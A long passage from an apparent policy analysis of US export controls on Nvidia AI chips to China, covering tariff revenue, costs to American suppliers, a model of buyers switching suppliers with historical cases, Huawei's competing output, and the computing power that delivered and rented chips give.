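The 25% share has a firmer legal basis than the 15% did, because the government collects it as a tariff on imports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia would normally ship it directly from Asia to a Chinese buyer. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the arrangement routed the chips through the United States so that the government could charge the tariff. The January rule supports that route, because only exports from the United States qualify for case-by-case review. Chips shipped to China from anywhere else still face a presumption of denial.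 The independent laboratory that samples each shipment must also test the chips in the United States.

The government's share hardly matters to the United States as income, though earning money from a trade may make a government reluctant to stop it. A full 25% of $2.4 billion is $600 million, roughly what the federal government collects in an hour. Even if Nvidia and AMD had delivered all 879,000 licensed chips at $25,000 each, the government would have received about $5.5 billion, or nine hours' revenue. None of the money goes to BIS, which decides on the licenses.

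The political value is probably greater. A President who takes a share can present a concession to China as a good deal for taxpayers, and then has a reason to defend it. Some officials wanted the sales to go ahead. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people, that BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed staff to approve them faster. *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections. Neither account establishes that the money was the reason. The timing in 2025 also counts against that explanation, because the government had promised to license the H20 several weeks before it announced any share.

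If the share affects policy, it should favor a middle course between a complete ban and repeal, since either would end the payments. A ban would leave no sales to charge for, and repeal would let Nvidia ship straight from Taiwan. The government therefore has a small reason to keep both the license requirement and the exceptions, which makes the control easier to loosen and somewhat harder to abolish. A critic would add that if a chip is too dangerous to sell to China, a 25% tariff paid by the buyer does not reduce the danger.

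### What controls cost American suppliers

Nvidia is an unusual company, and its experience is a poor guide to what an ordinary supplier loses. The most careful evidence on ordinary suppliers is in a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024). *Securing Technological Leadership?* examines American companies whose Chinese customers BIS added to the Entity List or one of two similar lists.

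They matched the lists to a commercial database of customers and suppliers and found 92 listed Chinese organizations with identifiable American suppliers. They then followed the affected suppliers from three years before the listing to three years after it, comparing them with American companies of similar size in the same industry that also exported to China but had no listed customers. The comparison is meant to remove the effects of anything that hit the whole industry, such as the tariffs of 2018 and 2019. Their analysis of company accounts covered 655 companies between 2007 and 2022, 126 of them affected.

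The suppliers pulled back from China further than the law required. They ended 50% to 75% more relationships with unlisted Chinese customers and signed up 60% to 68% fewer new Chinese customers. The paper suggests that companies feared later listings, or feared that an unlisted buyer would pass the goods to a listed one. The suppliers did not make up the loss elsewhere. Over the next three years, their number of American customers did not change significantly, and they did not shift toward customers in allied countries.

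Within days, the suppliers' shares fell 2.5% relative to what would be expected from the wider market's movements. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, for a total of about $130 billion across the 156 suppliers with usable share prices. Compared with similar companies, revenue fell by 8.6% and employment by 6.6%, while operating profit fell by a quarter of its average level. Banks lent the suppliers less and charged them more for loans. Capital spending did not fall significantly.

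These estimates may be an imperfect guide to the effects of chip controls, because most of the listings came before October 2022 and restricted sales to named customers, whereas the chip rules restrict a type of product for a whole country. The authors also left out 17 suppliers from the revenue and employment results because the customer's first listing was not the one that hurt the share price most. Leaving them out may have raised the estimates somewhat, though the authors report that including them gave similar but noisier results.

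The study suggests that repeal may not bring back much of the trade, because suppliers also cut ties that were always legal. It also suggests that pressure from sellers may be greatest soon after a control begins, because a company has less to gain from a fight once it has found other work for its staff and its shareholders have absorbed the loss. *Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a follow-up study by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli, found that mutual funds responded to export controls by selling shares in companies that export to China. Nvidia fits this pattern only partly. It removed China from its forecasts in 2025, which meant that investors no longer counted on the sales, yet Huang went on lobbying for months to get the H200 approved.

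### Lost revenue and research

The sellers' main public argument is that export controls can weaken the industry they are supposed to protect. Designing a new chip costs billions of dollars before any are sold, and sales in China help pay for it. Without those sales, the sellers argue, American companies will spend less on research and their lead will shrink. Huang said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country."

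The usual reply is that a chip company with more orders than it can fill loses very little when it gives up one customer, because it can sell the chip to another buyer or use the factory time to make another model. Nvidia's results support this strongly. Kress reported on the company's August 2025 earnings call, according to AlphaStreet's transcript, that H20 revenue had fallen by $4 billion in a quarter while total data center revenue still grew. Revenue grew by a record $10 billion the next quarter with almost no H20 sales, as Nvidia's *NVDA Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) shows, and cloud companies had no spare chips to rent out.

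By the autumn of 2026, Nvidia's sales to China were small. The company reported that its quarterly revenue had doubled in a year and that operating expenses, which include research, had risen 57% to $9.2 billion. In the same quarter it paid shareholders $28.1 billion in dividends and buybacks, nearly twelve times what it earned from licensed sales to China. A company in that position seems unlikely to cut research because it had lost its Chinese customers.

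The reply is weaker for chips that already exist. Nvidia could use future factory capacity for other products, but it took the charge because it could not easily find other buyers for finished H20s. The reply is also weaker for companies without a waiting list. The suppliers in the New York Fed study did not find replacement customers, and their revenue fell. It is unclear whether they also cut research, because the study measured capital spending, which covers buildings and machines, and did not report research spending separately.

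The reply also depends on the shortage lasting. Huang estimated in November 2025 that China could be worth about $50 billion a year to Nvidia. That was 22% of the company's annualized revenue at the time, and would have been 11% a year later. If American cloud companies cut their orders, the percentage would rise again, and Nvidia would have idle capacity to fill. Pressure to loosen the controls would then probably be much stronger than it was in 2026.

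### Those who gain from a control

In a shortage, export controls on China leave more chips for other buyers. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on capital projects in 2025 and would spend 75% more in 2026. Much of that money goes to data centers. If Nvidia ships fewer chips to China, these companies may get theirs sooner or pay less for them.

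The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Microsoft publicly supported the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority for scarce chips, and that Amazon's cloud business had privately told Senate staff that it did too. Nvidia fought the bill, which failed that December, but the January rule gave American buyers much of what they wanted. They still have a reason to keep any disagreement with Nvidia quiet, since they depend on it for their own chips.

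Research on economic sanctions offers a way to think about such groups. *Ending Economic Sanctions* (Dorussen and Mo, 2001) models the end of a sanction as part of a bargain between two governments. In the model, a government can deliberately tie itself to domestic groups that care about the dispute, so that it can credibly tell the other side it is unable to give way. This improves its position in the talks but makes the dispute harder to settle, because the groups will punish it for compromising. Dorussen and Mo also consider governments that keep sanctions for the political favors the sanctions make possible. They tested the argument on sanctions that began between 1914 and 1990 and found clear evidence that a government's ties to domestic groups affect how long sanctions last.

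On this account, American cloud companies would make a chip control more durable only if the government needed their support and had promised them something it could not easily take back. So far it has made no such promise. The executive can drop the preference for American buyers as easily as it adopted it, and doing so would do the President little harm with voters. Members of Congress who have publicly committed to stopping chip sales to China fit the account better, because backing down would embarrass them.

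The comparison is limited because a sanction usually punishes a policy that the other country could abandon, while the chip controls aim to preserve an American lead, and China can't end them by conceding a particular point. In *How Do International Sanctions End?*, Grauvogel and Attia (2020) also doubt that sanctions usually end in a single bargain. They describe a volatile process that may never end, citing Cuba, where Obama eased restrictions and Trump added new ones. The H20 and H200 decisions look more like that process. Within 20 months the government restricted the H20, licensed it for a price and then licensed the far better H200, and by December 2026 Congress was preparing to ban the next generation.

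Restrictions also benefit some producers in the country they target. Pond (2017), in *Economic Sanctions and Demand for Protection*, argues that sanctions shield local producers from foreign competition, and those producers then use their profits to press their government for lasting protection. China's chip designers fit that description.

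## Buyers who switch to other suppliers

A buyer that has paid for a substitute may not return when an export control ends, especially if it expects the government to change the policy again. A simple calculation shows how a buyer can stay away even after most of the risk that made it switch has passed.

### A model of leaving and returning

Suppose a company buys its chips abroad and could use domestic ones instead. The domestic chips would cost it an extra *c* a year because they are slower or use more power. Losing its foreign supply would cost it *L*, and the company puts the yearly chance of that at *p*, so its expected yearly loss is *pL*. Switching to domestic chips would cost *K*, mostly for rewriting software, and switching back would cost *R*. At an interest rate *r*, these one-time costs are equivalent to *rK* and *rR* a year.

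- The company leaves its foreign supplier when *pL* > *c* + *rK*.
- It returns when *pL* < *c* − *rR*.

For example, a company might face an extra running cost of $20 million a year with an alternative supplier, a loss of $200 million if its current supplier is cut off, a switching cost of $300 million and a return cost of $100 million. At an interest rate of 10%, the switching cost is equivalent to $30 million a year and the return cost to $10 million a year. The company leaves when its expected loss from a cut-off exceeds 20 + 30 = $50 million a year, a yearly risk above 25%. It returns only when the expected loss falls below 20 − 10 = $10 million a year, a risk below 5%. Between 5% and 25%, it stays with whichever supplier it has.

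If a new control raises the risk from 3% to 30%, the company switches to another supplier. If repeal then lowers the risk to 10%, the company does not switch back, even though a 10% risk would not have made it leave. To win it back at that risk, the old supplier would have to cut its price by more than $10 million a year.

The substitute may also improve in the meantime. If the extra running cost falls from $20 million to $5 million, the right-hand side of the second condition becomes negative, and the company won't return even if it sees no risk. So the length of a ban matters as well as its severity.

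Real buyers can also split their orders between two suppliers. When the risk keeps changing, they have a reason to wait before switching or returning, which pushes the two thresholds further apart. Governments can also subsidize the switch or forbid buyers from returning.

### Satellites and the "ITAR-free" label

In March 1999, under a law passed the year before, the United States put commercial communications satellites back under its arms-export rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Manufacturers then needed State Department approval even to discuss technical performance with a customer or arrange insurance, according to *The effects of export control on the space industry* in The Space Review.

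American manufacturers won 75% of contracts for commercial geostationary satellites between 1995 and 1999 but only 38% in the first seven months of 2000, according to Mowry (2000), in the trade column *Common Ground*. A few large orders can swing a seven-month figure, but The Space Review also reports that Arabsat ordered two satellites from the European company Astrium in 2003 instead of from its usual builder, Lockheed Martin, mainly because it feared that export rules would delay delivery. No Chinese operator had bought a satellite subject to the US rules since the rules changed.

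In 2002, the French company Alcatel Space began marketing an "ITAR-free" satellite, which had no American parts controlled under the US arms export rules. Its successor, Thales Alenia Space, continued the line with some funding from the European and French space agencies, as Satellite Today's *ITAR* (2008) reports. The satellite appealed to customers mainly because they could launch it on Chinese rockets. Alcatel's market share doubled from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004.

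Hoffner (2020) argues in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* that the export rules get too much of the blame for the fall in the American share of satellite manufacturing revenue. That share fell from 63% in 1996–98 to 41% in 2002–05, but by 2013 it had reached 69%, with the arms rules still in force. The fall coincided with the collapse of the dot-com boom, and the American satellite operators Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt around the same time. The industry also records revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so some of the 1996–98 revenue came from satellites ordered under the earlier arms rules. By 2013 Thales had scrapped its ITAR-free line. A State Department investigation found that the line's best-selling model had contained controlled American parts all along, because some suppliers had not obtained licenses.

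The recovery fits the model if buyers could easily switch back. A satellite operator buys each satellite separately and can return to an American builder for the next one. Intelsat chose Astrium in 2000, partly because it feared ITAR, and ordered from the American company Loral in 2004 as part of a wider deal. But when the United States moved satellites back to the Commerce Department's list in 2014, it kept the ban on sales to China, which had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites. The case therefore can't show whether Chinese customers would have returned.

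### Soybeans and Brazil

On June 27, 1973, after soybean prices had more than tripled in a year, the Nixon administration embargoed soybean exports. Within a week it replaced the embargo with licenses that let exporters ship half of what they had contracted to deliver. It lifted those limits in the autumn. Japan bought about nine-tenths of its soybeans from the United States and used them for tofu and soy sauce as well as animal feed.

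Japan responded by helping to develop a second supplier. Prime Minister Kakuei Tanaka visited Brazil in 1974, and from 1979 to 2001 the two countries ran a joint program to turn the Cerrado, Brazil's savanna, into farmland. Brazil grew about 5 million tonnes of soybeans in 1973 and about 15 million in 1980. It now grows more than 150 million and exports more than the United States.

The embargo explains only a small part of that growth. Brazil's harvest had already tripled between 1970 and 1973, before Japan had any reason to seek other suppliers. The joint program opened about 350,000 hectares, less than 1% of the land on which Brazil now grows soybeans. Brazilian scientists bred varieties that could grow in the tropics and learned how to treat the Cerrado's acidic soil, the government gave farmers cheap credit, and much later China began buying enormous amounts. Japan's investment probably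 helped most as evidence that farming there could work.

Japan never stopped buying American soybeans, and still gets around 70% of its supply from the United States. A second source reduces the damage from a cut-off, so it can make a buyer more willing to stay with its first supplier. In the model, if the loss from a cut-off falls from $200 million to $100 million, the buyer leaves only when the yearly risk of a cut-off is above 50%. American farmers kept most of their Japanese sales but gained a competitor in every other market.

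### Japanese chemicals for Korean chips

In July 2019, during a dispute over wartime forced labor, Japan began requiring individual licenses for exports of three chemicals to South Korea. Two of them were essential to chipmaking: hydrogen fluoride, which etches and cleans silicon wafers, and photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used to print circuits. Japan continued to approve shipments, and Korean chip factories kept running.

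South Korean buyers still shifted away from Japanese suppliers, at least for hydrogen fluoride. South Korea's imports of it from Japan fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $8 million in 2022, and Japan's share of South Korea's hydrogen fluoride imports fell from about 42% to about 8%. South Korea exported about $127 billion worth of chips in 2018, some 1,900 times what it paid Japan for hydrogen fluoride, so even a small risk of a stoppage could justify an expensive substitute.

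Photoresist was much harder to replace. Japan's share of Korea's photoresist imports fell only from about 93% to about 77%. Some of the replacement came from a Belgian plant controlled by the Japanese company JSR, so a buyer that switches to imports from another country can still depend on the same firms.

Japan lifted the license requirement in March 2023, after relations had improved. By then Korean chipmakers had tested and approved domestic hydrogen fluoride, a process that can take many months, and had little reason to switch back. The South Korean government also helped by funding domestic materials, which it had done since 2001 and increased sharply after 2019. Without that support, fewer companies might have switched. But the earlier subsidies had not displaced Japanese suppliers, so the controls probably made companies switch sooner.

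### How much of China's market Nvidia has lost

China is the largest case and the hardest to measure. Jensen Huang said Nvidia had about 95% of the market before the controls, according to ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In October 2025 he put the share at zero, as Fortune's *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China* (2025) reports. The research firm IDC found a much larger share in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026).

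| Estimate | Period | Nvidia | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | Before the controls | About 95% | Not given |
| Bernstein | 2025 | About 40% | About 40% |
| Huang | October 2025 | 0% | Not given |
| IDC | January–June 2026 | 34% | 28% |
| Bernstein, forecast | 2026 | About 8% | About 50% |

These figures probably measure different things. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped in China over six months when the H200 had barely begun to arrive, so most of them must have been other models. A unit count also gives a weak graphics card the same weight as a top training chip. Huang had a reason to stress the loss because he was arguing for looser controls.

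Still, Chinese buyers are shifting to domestic suppliers. IDC found that Nvidia's shipments had fallen 44% in a year, which implies a drop of about 530,000 chips from about 1.2 million in the first half of 2025. Huawei's shipments rose from more than 300,000 to 572,000, an increase of at most 272,000. Smaller Chinese companies made up some of the difference. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, had 7% of the market, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, and nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers that IDC tracks shipped more than a year earlier.

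### Beijing's limits on purchases

Many of these buyers would go back to Nvidia if their government let them. Soon after the US government agreed to license the H20 again in July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected security flaws, which the company denied. Chinese officials then urged companies to avoid the chip, and in September the regulator told large technology firms to stop ordering an even weaker Nvidia card.

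Beijing set up something like the American licensing system for imports of the H200. Companies had to apply, stating how many chips they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Total approvals might come to fewer than 200,000 chips. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that officials wanted companies to use the H200 for training models and to favor Chinese chips for inference, the work of running a finished model. James reports that most of the chips each company could buy under its US license had to stay outside the mainland.

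Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips remained high. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were offering a server with eight H200s for more than 6 million yuan, or roughly $900,000. That was about three times the price a year earlier, according to one of AsiaOne's sources. AsiaOne also reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia card, the RTX Pro 5500, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. If Nvidia delivers those cards, its share of units could rise again, whatever happens to the H200.

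One reason for the demand is CUDA, the software platform most AI developers have used to write code for Nvidia's chips. *China's Nvidia H200 pivot reveals why CUDA still rules AI* (Li, 2026) links Beijing's partial opening to developers' continued reliance on CUDA. A company that moves to Huawei's chips has to adapt its code to Huawei's software and find the errors this introduces. This work accounts for most of *K* in the model. But if the company keeps its old CUDA code working, as many do, *R* may be quite small.

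For a Chinese internet company, then, the return condition may already hold. But Beijing counts the damage a cut-off would do to the whole country during a crisis, a much larger *L* than any one company faces. It may therefore want to stop a company that wants to return, even though both face the same risk of a cut-off. Analysts quoted in *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026) saw the July opening as a temporary way to ease a shortage of training chips, with self-sufficiency still the goal.

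### What Chinese factories can make

China's limits on imports would do it less harm if its own factories could meet demand. They can't yet, although they have done better than some American officials expected. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. By IDC's count, Huawei shipped more than 300,000 in the first six months.

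Part of the gap has to do with where the silicon came from. Before the end of 2024, TSMC made more than two million dies, by outside estimates, for a Chinese customer that turned out to be supplying Huawei. A die is the piece of silicon at the heart of a chip. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips uses two, so that stock alone could have supported about a million chips. Huawei's 2025 shipments are therefore a poor measure of what Chinese factories could produce. Its 2026 shipments are a better measure, though nobody outside Huawei knows how much of the old stock remains.

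SMIC, Huawei's main domestic chip manufacturer, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines because of export controls on chipmaking equipment. It uses older machines instead, printing the finest patterns in several passes. Each pass takes machine time and adds another chance of a defect, so SMIC gets fewer working chips from its equipment.

Memory may limit China's output of AI chips as much as processor manufacturing does, because processors need memory attached before they can be sold as finished AI chips. Chinese companies bought large stocks of high-bandwidth memory from South Korea before the United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. The Chinese memory maker CXMT has been developing its own version, and Huawei announced in September 2025 that its Ascend 950 chips would use memory of Huawei's own design.

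ABC News cites industry analysts who consider the Ascend 950 series roughly comparable to the H200 by some measures. Their memory is similar, with Huawei's specifications for the faster of two versions listing 144 gigabytes at 4 terabytes per second, against 141 gigabytes at 4.8 for the H200. Huawei announced computing power of 1,000 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, which gives a TPP of 8,000, about half the H200's. IDC counts a Huawei chip and an H200 equally, so Huawei's share of computing power is probably smaller than its share of units. Huawei compensates for its slower chips by connecting thousands of them into one system, which takes more chips and more electricity.

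### Why Chinese chipmakers may want imports kept out

Demand exceeds supply, so Huawei can sell nearly everything it makes, and imported H200s take few sales from it today. Protection from imports matters to Huawei mainly for later years. SMIC and others are building capacity and will need customers for its output, but a buyer that has just filled a data center with Nvidia chips will not need many from Huawei.

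Software makes early customers even more valuable. Each company that adapts its models to Huawei's chips finds faults, writes tools and trains engineers, which makes the next company's switch cheaper. In the model, a larger user base lowers both *c* and *K*. Most buyers will put off that work if they can get as many Nvidia chips as they want, so a rival chipmaker may value a few years of use protected from Nvidia's competition more than immediate revenue.

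Investors have also bet that Beijing will keep protecting domestic chipmakers. Shares in Moore Threads, a Chinese designer of graphics chips, rose more than fivefold on their first day of trading in Shanghai in December 2025. Such companies would be worth considerably less if Beijing opened the market to foreign chips, and local governments and state funds own stakes in many of them.

The buyers are powerful too, and they want more chips than domestic companies can supply. Some also have a stake in domestic chipmaking. Alibaba needs H200s for its cloud business but owns T-Head, the second-largest Chinese supplier in IDC's count, and Baidu controls the chip designer Kunlunxin. There is little public evidence about how hard any of these companies lobby Beijing. Reserving inference for domestic chips while admitting some H200s for training partly satisfies both buyers and domestic chipmakers,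 but a government worried only about security might do the same.

### Did the controls cause the switch?

One reading is that American controls created Nvidia's Chinese competitors by giving Huawei customers it could not win in open competition. By Huang's estimate, Nvidia had 95% of the Chinese market until Washington intervened, so customers were not leaving on their own. The United States then banned Nvidia's best chips, banned the weaker ones it designed as replacements, and later allowed them again for a fee. On this view, a Chinese buyer who watched this would reasonably put the yearly risk of a cut-off far above 25%.

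The other reading is that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips. It set up a national fund for the semiconductor industry in 2014, and in 2015 its industrial plan *Made in China 2025* set targets for domestic production of key components. Huawei released its first Ascend training chip in 2019, three years before the October 2022 rule. If Beijing meant to push Nvidia out as soon as domestic chips were good enough, the controls only cost American companies some years of sales and slowed China in the meantime. Beijing's refusal to admit large numbers of H200s after Washington approved them fits this reading well.

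Beijing's policy of promoting domestic chips and the American export controls both seem to have moved Chinese buyers away from Nvidia. The policy was older than the controls, but for eight years it had little effect on what Chinese AI companies bought, because Nvidia's chips were better and were easy to get until the controls restricted them. The controls came in stages, starting with the restrictions on Huawei in 2019, so some of the effort that looks independent of the 2022 rule was a response to earlier American measures. Without any controls, Nvidia would probably still have lost share in the 2020s, but more slowly and from a much higher starting point. Nobody can say how much more slowly, because no comparable market had the policy without the controls.

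In July 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that selling China weaker chips, such as the H20, would get its developers "addicted" to American technology. The Financial Times reported the following month that senior Chinese officials had found his remarks insulting and had hardened their stance against the H20 as a result.

### The economics of coercion and diversification

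*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) treats this kind of refusal as a normal response to pressure. It models a dominant country, or hegemon, that can threaten to withhold goods or services from foreign companies. A company gives in if complying costs less than losing access. The hegemon's power is therefore the difference between what the company earns with access and without it.

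Other governments anticipate the threat and subsidize domestic alternatives or restrict the hegemon's products to give their companies a fallback. In the paper's simplest version, which is about financial services, every country finds it best to cut itself off completely. They all end up worse off than they would be without coercion or defenses against it, because each ignores the scale and efficiency that others lose when it withdraws.

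Clayton and colleagues also show that power rises steeply as the hegemon's share of an input approaches 100%, so a supplier with 95% is much more powerful than one with 85%. If the elasticity of substitution is 3, buyers cut their relative purchases of a chip by 3% when its relative price rises by 1%. A standard formula then implies that losing a supplier with a share *s* of spending multiplies the buyer's costs by 1/√(1 − *s*). Costs rise 4.5-fold at a share of 95%, 2.6-fold at 85%, and only 23% at 34%, which is IDC's figure for Nvidia in China.

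The last number is too low for China today because the formula assumes that the remaining suppliers can expand freely, and Chinese chipmakers can't. IDC's figure is also a share of units, while the formula requires a share of spending. But the comparison shows why Beijing might put up with a mediocre domestic chip, since the first 10 or 15 percentage points of diversification remove much of an outsider's leverage.

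*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion*, a second paper by Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), argues that hegemons often get more by pressing companies than by pressing governments, because a company considers only its own costs. This helps explain why Chinese companies and their government disagree, and the license terms for the H200 fit the pattern. A Chinese cloud company may be willing to screen its customers and let its supplier give BIS a list of remote users to get the chips. Beijing has to consider what an American agency could learn from many such lists, so it has grounds to reject terms that its companies would accept.

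The theory fits American policy only partly. In the model, the hegemon wants foreigners to keep buying so that its threats stay effective, and Lutnick's argument for selling the H20 follows that logic. But supporters of strict controls mainly want to slow China's progress in AI, and they may be willing to give up leverage over Chinese buyers to delay it by a few years. For them, a switch to Huawei is a failure only if the controls make Huawei's chips good and plentiful sooner than they would otherwise have been.

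Clayton and colleagues recommend that a government that wants to keep its customers make a credible commitment to restraint. A hegemon can gain by accepting rules that limit its own use of threats, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. The United States would find it hard to make such a commitment about chips, because BIS can rewrite its rules within days and companies have almost no way to challenge them in court. The chip provisions in the December 2026 defense bill would limit only the executive's power to allow sales, and no American law guarantees foreign buyers a continued supply.

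## Chips already delivered

BIS can revoke an export license in a day, but chips that have already reached the buyer keep working. A government that wrongly blocks a sale can approve it later, though some customers may have gone elsewhere by then, while one that wrongly approves a sale can usually only stop further shipments. US rules still apply to a chip after export, so a Chinese company that resells an H200 without permission may break American law, but US officials can't seize the chip from a data center in China.

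### How quickly the stock shrinks

The number of chips a country has next year equals the number it has this year, less those it retires, plus new deliveries:

S(t+1) = (1 − d) × S(t) + N(t)

Here S is the stock, d is the share retired each year and N is the year's deliveries. Export controls work almost entirely on N.

Suppose a government allows chip exports for one year, 500,000 chips arrive, and the government then bans exports again. If owners retire a fifth of the remaining chips each year, 400,000 still run after one year, 320,000 after two and 256,000 after three.

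A fifth a year means an average life of five years, close to the five or six years over which large cloud companies write off their servers. Many chips last longer. Nvidia executives said in February 2026 that much of the company's six-year-old Ampere generation was sold out in the cloud, according to *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a report from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. Google has said that even its eight-year-old AI chips are fully used. These statements show that old chips are still worth running, but they don't show how many have failed.

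Meta reported in 2024 that faults in chips or their memory had interrupted 54 days of training on 16,384 H100s about 220 times, a yearly rate of about 9%. Some of those chips probably worked again after a restart or repair, so permanent losses may have been lower, at least while the chips were new. Chinese owners have more reason than American ones to keep old chips, because they can't easily buy better ones. An annual loss rate of 5% to 10% therefore seems more plausible for China than 20%.

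Newer chips make the surviving stock less valuable by comparison. The last column of the table shows how many new chips would match the total speed of the old chips that remain after three years, assuming that the speed of the best new chip doubles every two years.

| Retired each year | Still running after 3 years | Still running after 6 years | Equivalent in new chips after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
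| 5% | 429,000 | 368,000 | 152,000 |
| 10% | 365,000 | 266,000 | 129,000 |
| 20% | 256,000 | 131,000 | 91,000 |
| One third | 148,000 | 44,000 | 52,000 |

The last column matters if the aim is to keep an American lead, but less if the aim is to prevent a specific use, such as training a model that can carry out cyberattacks, because an old chip still does as many calculations as when it was new.

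Old chips also lose value slowly when buyers can't get new ones. IFP reports that the typical H200 rental price rose from about $3.20 an hour at the end of 2024 to about $4.00 a year later. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) reports that a university procurement result in October 2026 listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan (roughly $66,000) each. That is more than twice the $27,000 that Chinese buyers had reportedly been offered early in the year.

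### How much H200 sales would add to China's computing power

Most published estimates start from the volume cap in the January 2026 rule. IFP assumed that about half of the 4.3 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2025 were H200s and that three-quarters of those went to the United States. On those assumptions, the cap would allow about 800,000 H200s. IFP estimated an upper limit of about a million for all eligible chips. A million chips would give Chinese AI companies about four times as much computing power as China's own factories could add in 2026.

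*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), put the cap at about 890,000 chips and concluded that they would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline. That baseline makes more sense as one year's new supply, since it can hardly include all the chips China owns. *Diversion and resale* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, implies that China had the equivalent of about 2 million H100s at the end of 2025, including smuggled ones. An H200 computes as fast as an H100, so 890,000 H200s would have added about 45% to that stock.

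Analysts also disagree about how much China can make. IFP's figures imply 2026 output equal to about 250,000 H200s. The Center for a New American Security, another think tank, averaged several estimates for Huawei alone and got 390,000, according to *Regulations and implications of selling Nvidia's H200 chips*. Both figures may be too low, because IDC counted 572,000 Huawei chips in the first half of 2026. If each had half the processing power of an H200, as the Ascend 950 does, Huawei was supplying the equivalent of about 570,000 H200s a year. Another 890,000 H200s would add 156% to that supply. However, Huawei may have made some of its chips with its old stock of TSMC silicon, which it can't replace.

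An earlier IFP report, *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China*, estimated that the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the computing power produced in 2026 as China if no chips were exported or smuggled there. Unrestricted H200 sales would cut that to between 6.7 and 1.2 times, depending mainly on how many chips Chinese companies bought. The low end assumes no cap on sales volume, but the January rule includes one.

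Producing H200s for China can also reduce U.S. computing power, because newer chips need the same memory. IFP calculated that making 100,000 H200s could delay about 75,000 of Nvidia's B200s, an early Blackwell chip. The United States would then lose 1.7 times the processing power that China gained. This is a maximum, since it assumes that memory makers can't raise output. IFP found only weak evidence that selling China the H200s already in warehouses would leave American customers short.

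Actual deliveries have been much smaller than any of these scenarios. Nvidia's licensed sales imply roughly 96,000 H200s, about a tenth of the IAPS cap. That many would add about 5% to the stock implied by Epoch AI's figures. IAPS calculated that 280,000 H200s would let the Chinese AI company DeepSeek match Colossus 2, a large xAI data center, as it stood in March 2026. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s by August.

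The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are harder to classify. For export control purposes they are already in China, but if Nvidia still owns most of them, as its sales figures suggest, it could send them somewhere else.

Forecasts for later years depend even more on how much Chinese factories produce. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026), the research firm Rhodium Group modeled a strict policy that ended H200 licenses and enforced the rules on smuggling and remote access. The policy would double the American lead in available computing power in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. By 2030 the lead would be 17 times if Chinese production grew slowly, but only 5 times if it grew quickly. Rhodium modeled the three measures together, so its results don't show how much ending H200 sales would achieve alone.

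### What an owner still needs from the seller

According to Techkoll, Huang told senators in December 2026 that China should be able to buy older chips so that it stays dependent on American technology. A delivered chip leaves its owner somewhat dependent on Nvidia, but that dependence doesn't let anyone switch the chip off, since an H200 can run without contacting Nvidia.

Software is probably the most important continuing tie between Nvidia and the owners of its chips. Nvidia's updates fix security flaws and help new AI models run faster. But owners can keep using the version they have, and anyone can download much of the software. Nvidia usually supports old chips for years. It dropped support for its Volta chips, which dated from 2017, when it released CUDA 13 in 2025.

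A ban would stop Nvidia from replacing faulty chips under warranty, but some repairs don't depend on Nvidia. Independent workshops in Shenzhen were already repairing A100s and H100s in 2025, and one said it handled up to 500 chips a month. They can take working parts from broken servers. Memory is harder to replace because it sits in the same package as the processor and only a few companies make it.

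A large cluster also needs switches and cables to connect its servers. A working cluster already has them, so a ban on networking equipment mostly makes the cluster harder to expand. Chinese companies also make Ethernet switches, which can replace Nvidia's networking products with some loss of speed.

Cutting off parts and support raises d, the retirement rate in the stock equation. If d doubled from 10% to 20%, 256,000 chips would still be running after three years instead of 365,000. That loss is significant, but it happens slowly enough to give the owner time to find substitutes.

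### Rented chips

A cloud company can cut off a customer in minutes and keep the chips, although the November 2026 rule on remote access gives existing data centers a transition period.

Rented chips are important to Chinese AI developers. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank. Rogelberg cites an estimate that ByteDance would be renting the equivalent of about 60,000 top Blackwell chips from American cloud companies by the end of 2026. The estimate is very uncertain, with a range of 10,000 to 200,000. If each Blackwell is as fast as a B200, 60,000 of them equal about 136,000 H200s, more than Nvidia appears to have sold to all of China under the new licenses.

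Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that there was "largely no difference" between using chips remotely and having them. That is mostly right for a company training a model this year, but the difference is large for a government that may change its mind, because a rental can be ended. Ending it can't undo what the customer has already done with the chips, however. A developer that has finished training a model can copy it to its own computers and keep using it after losing access.

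### Checking where a chip is

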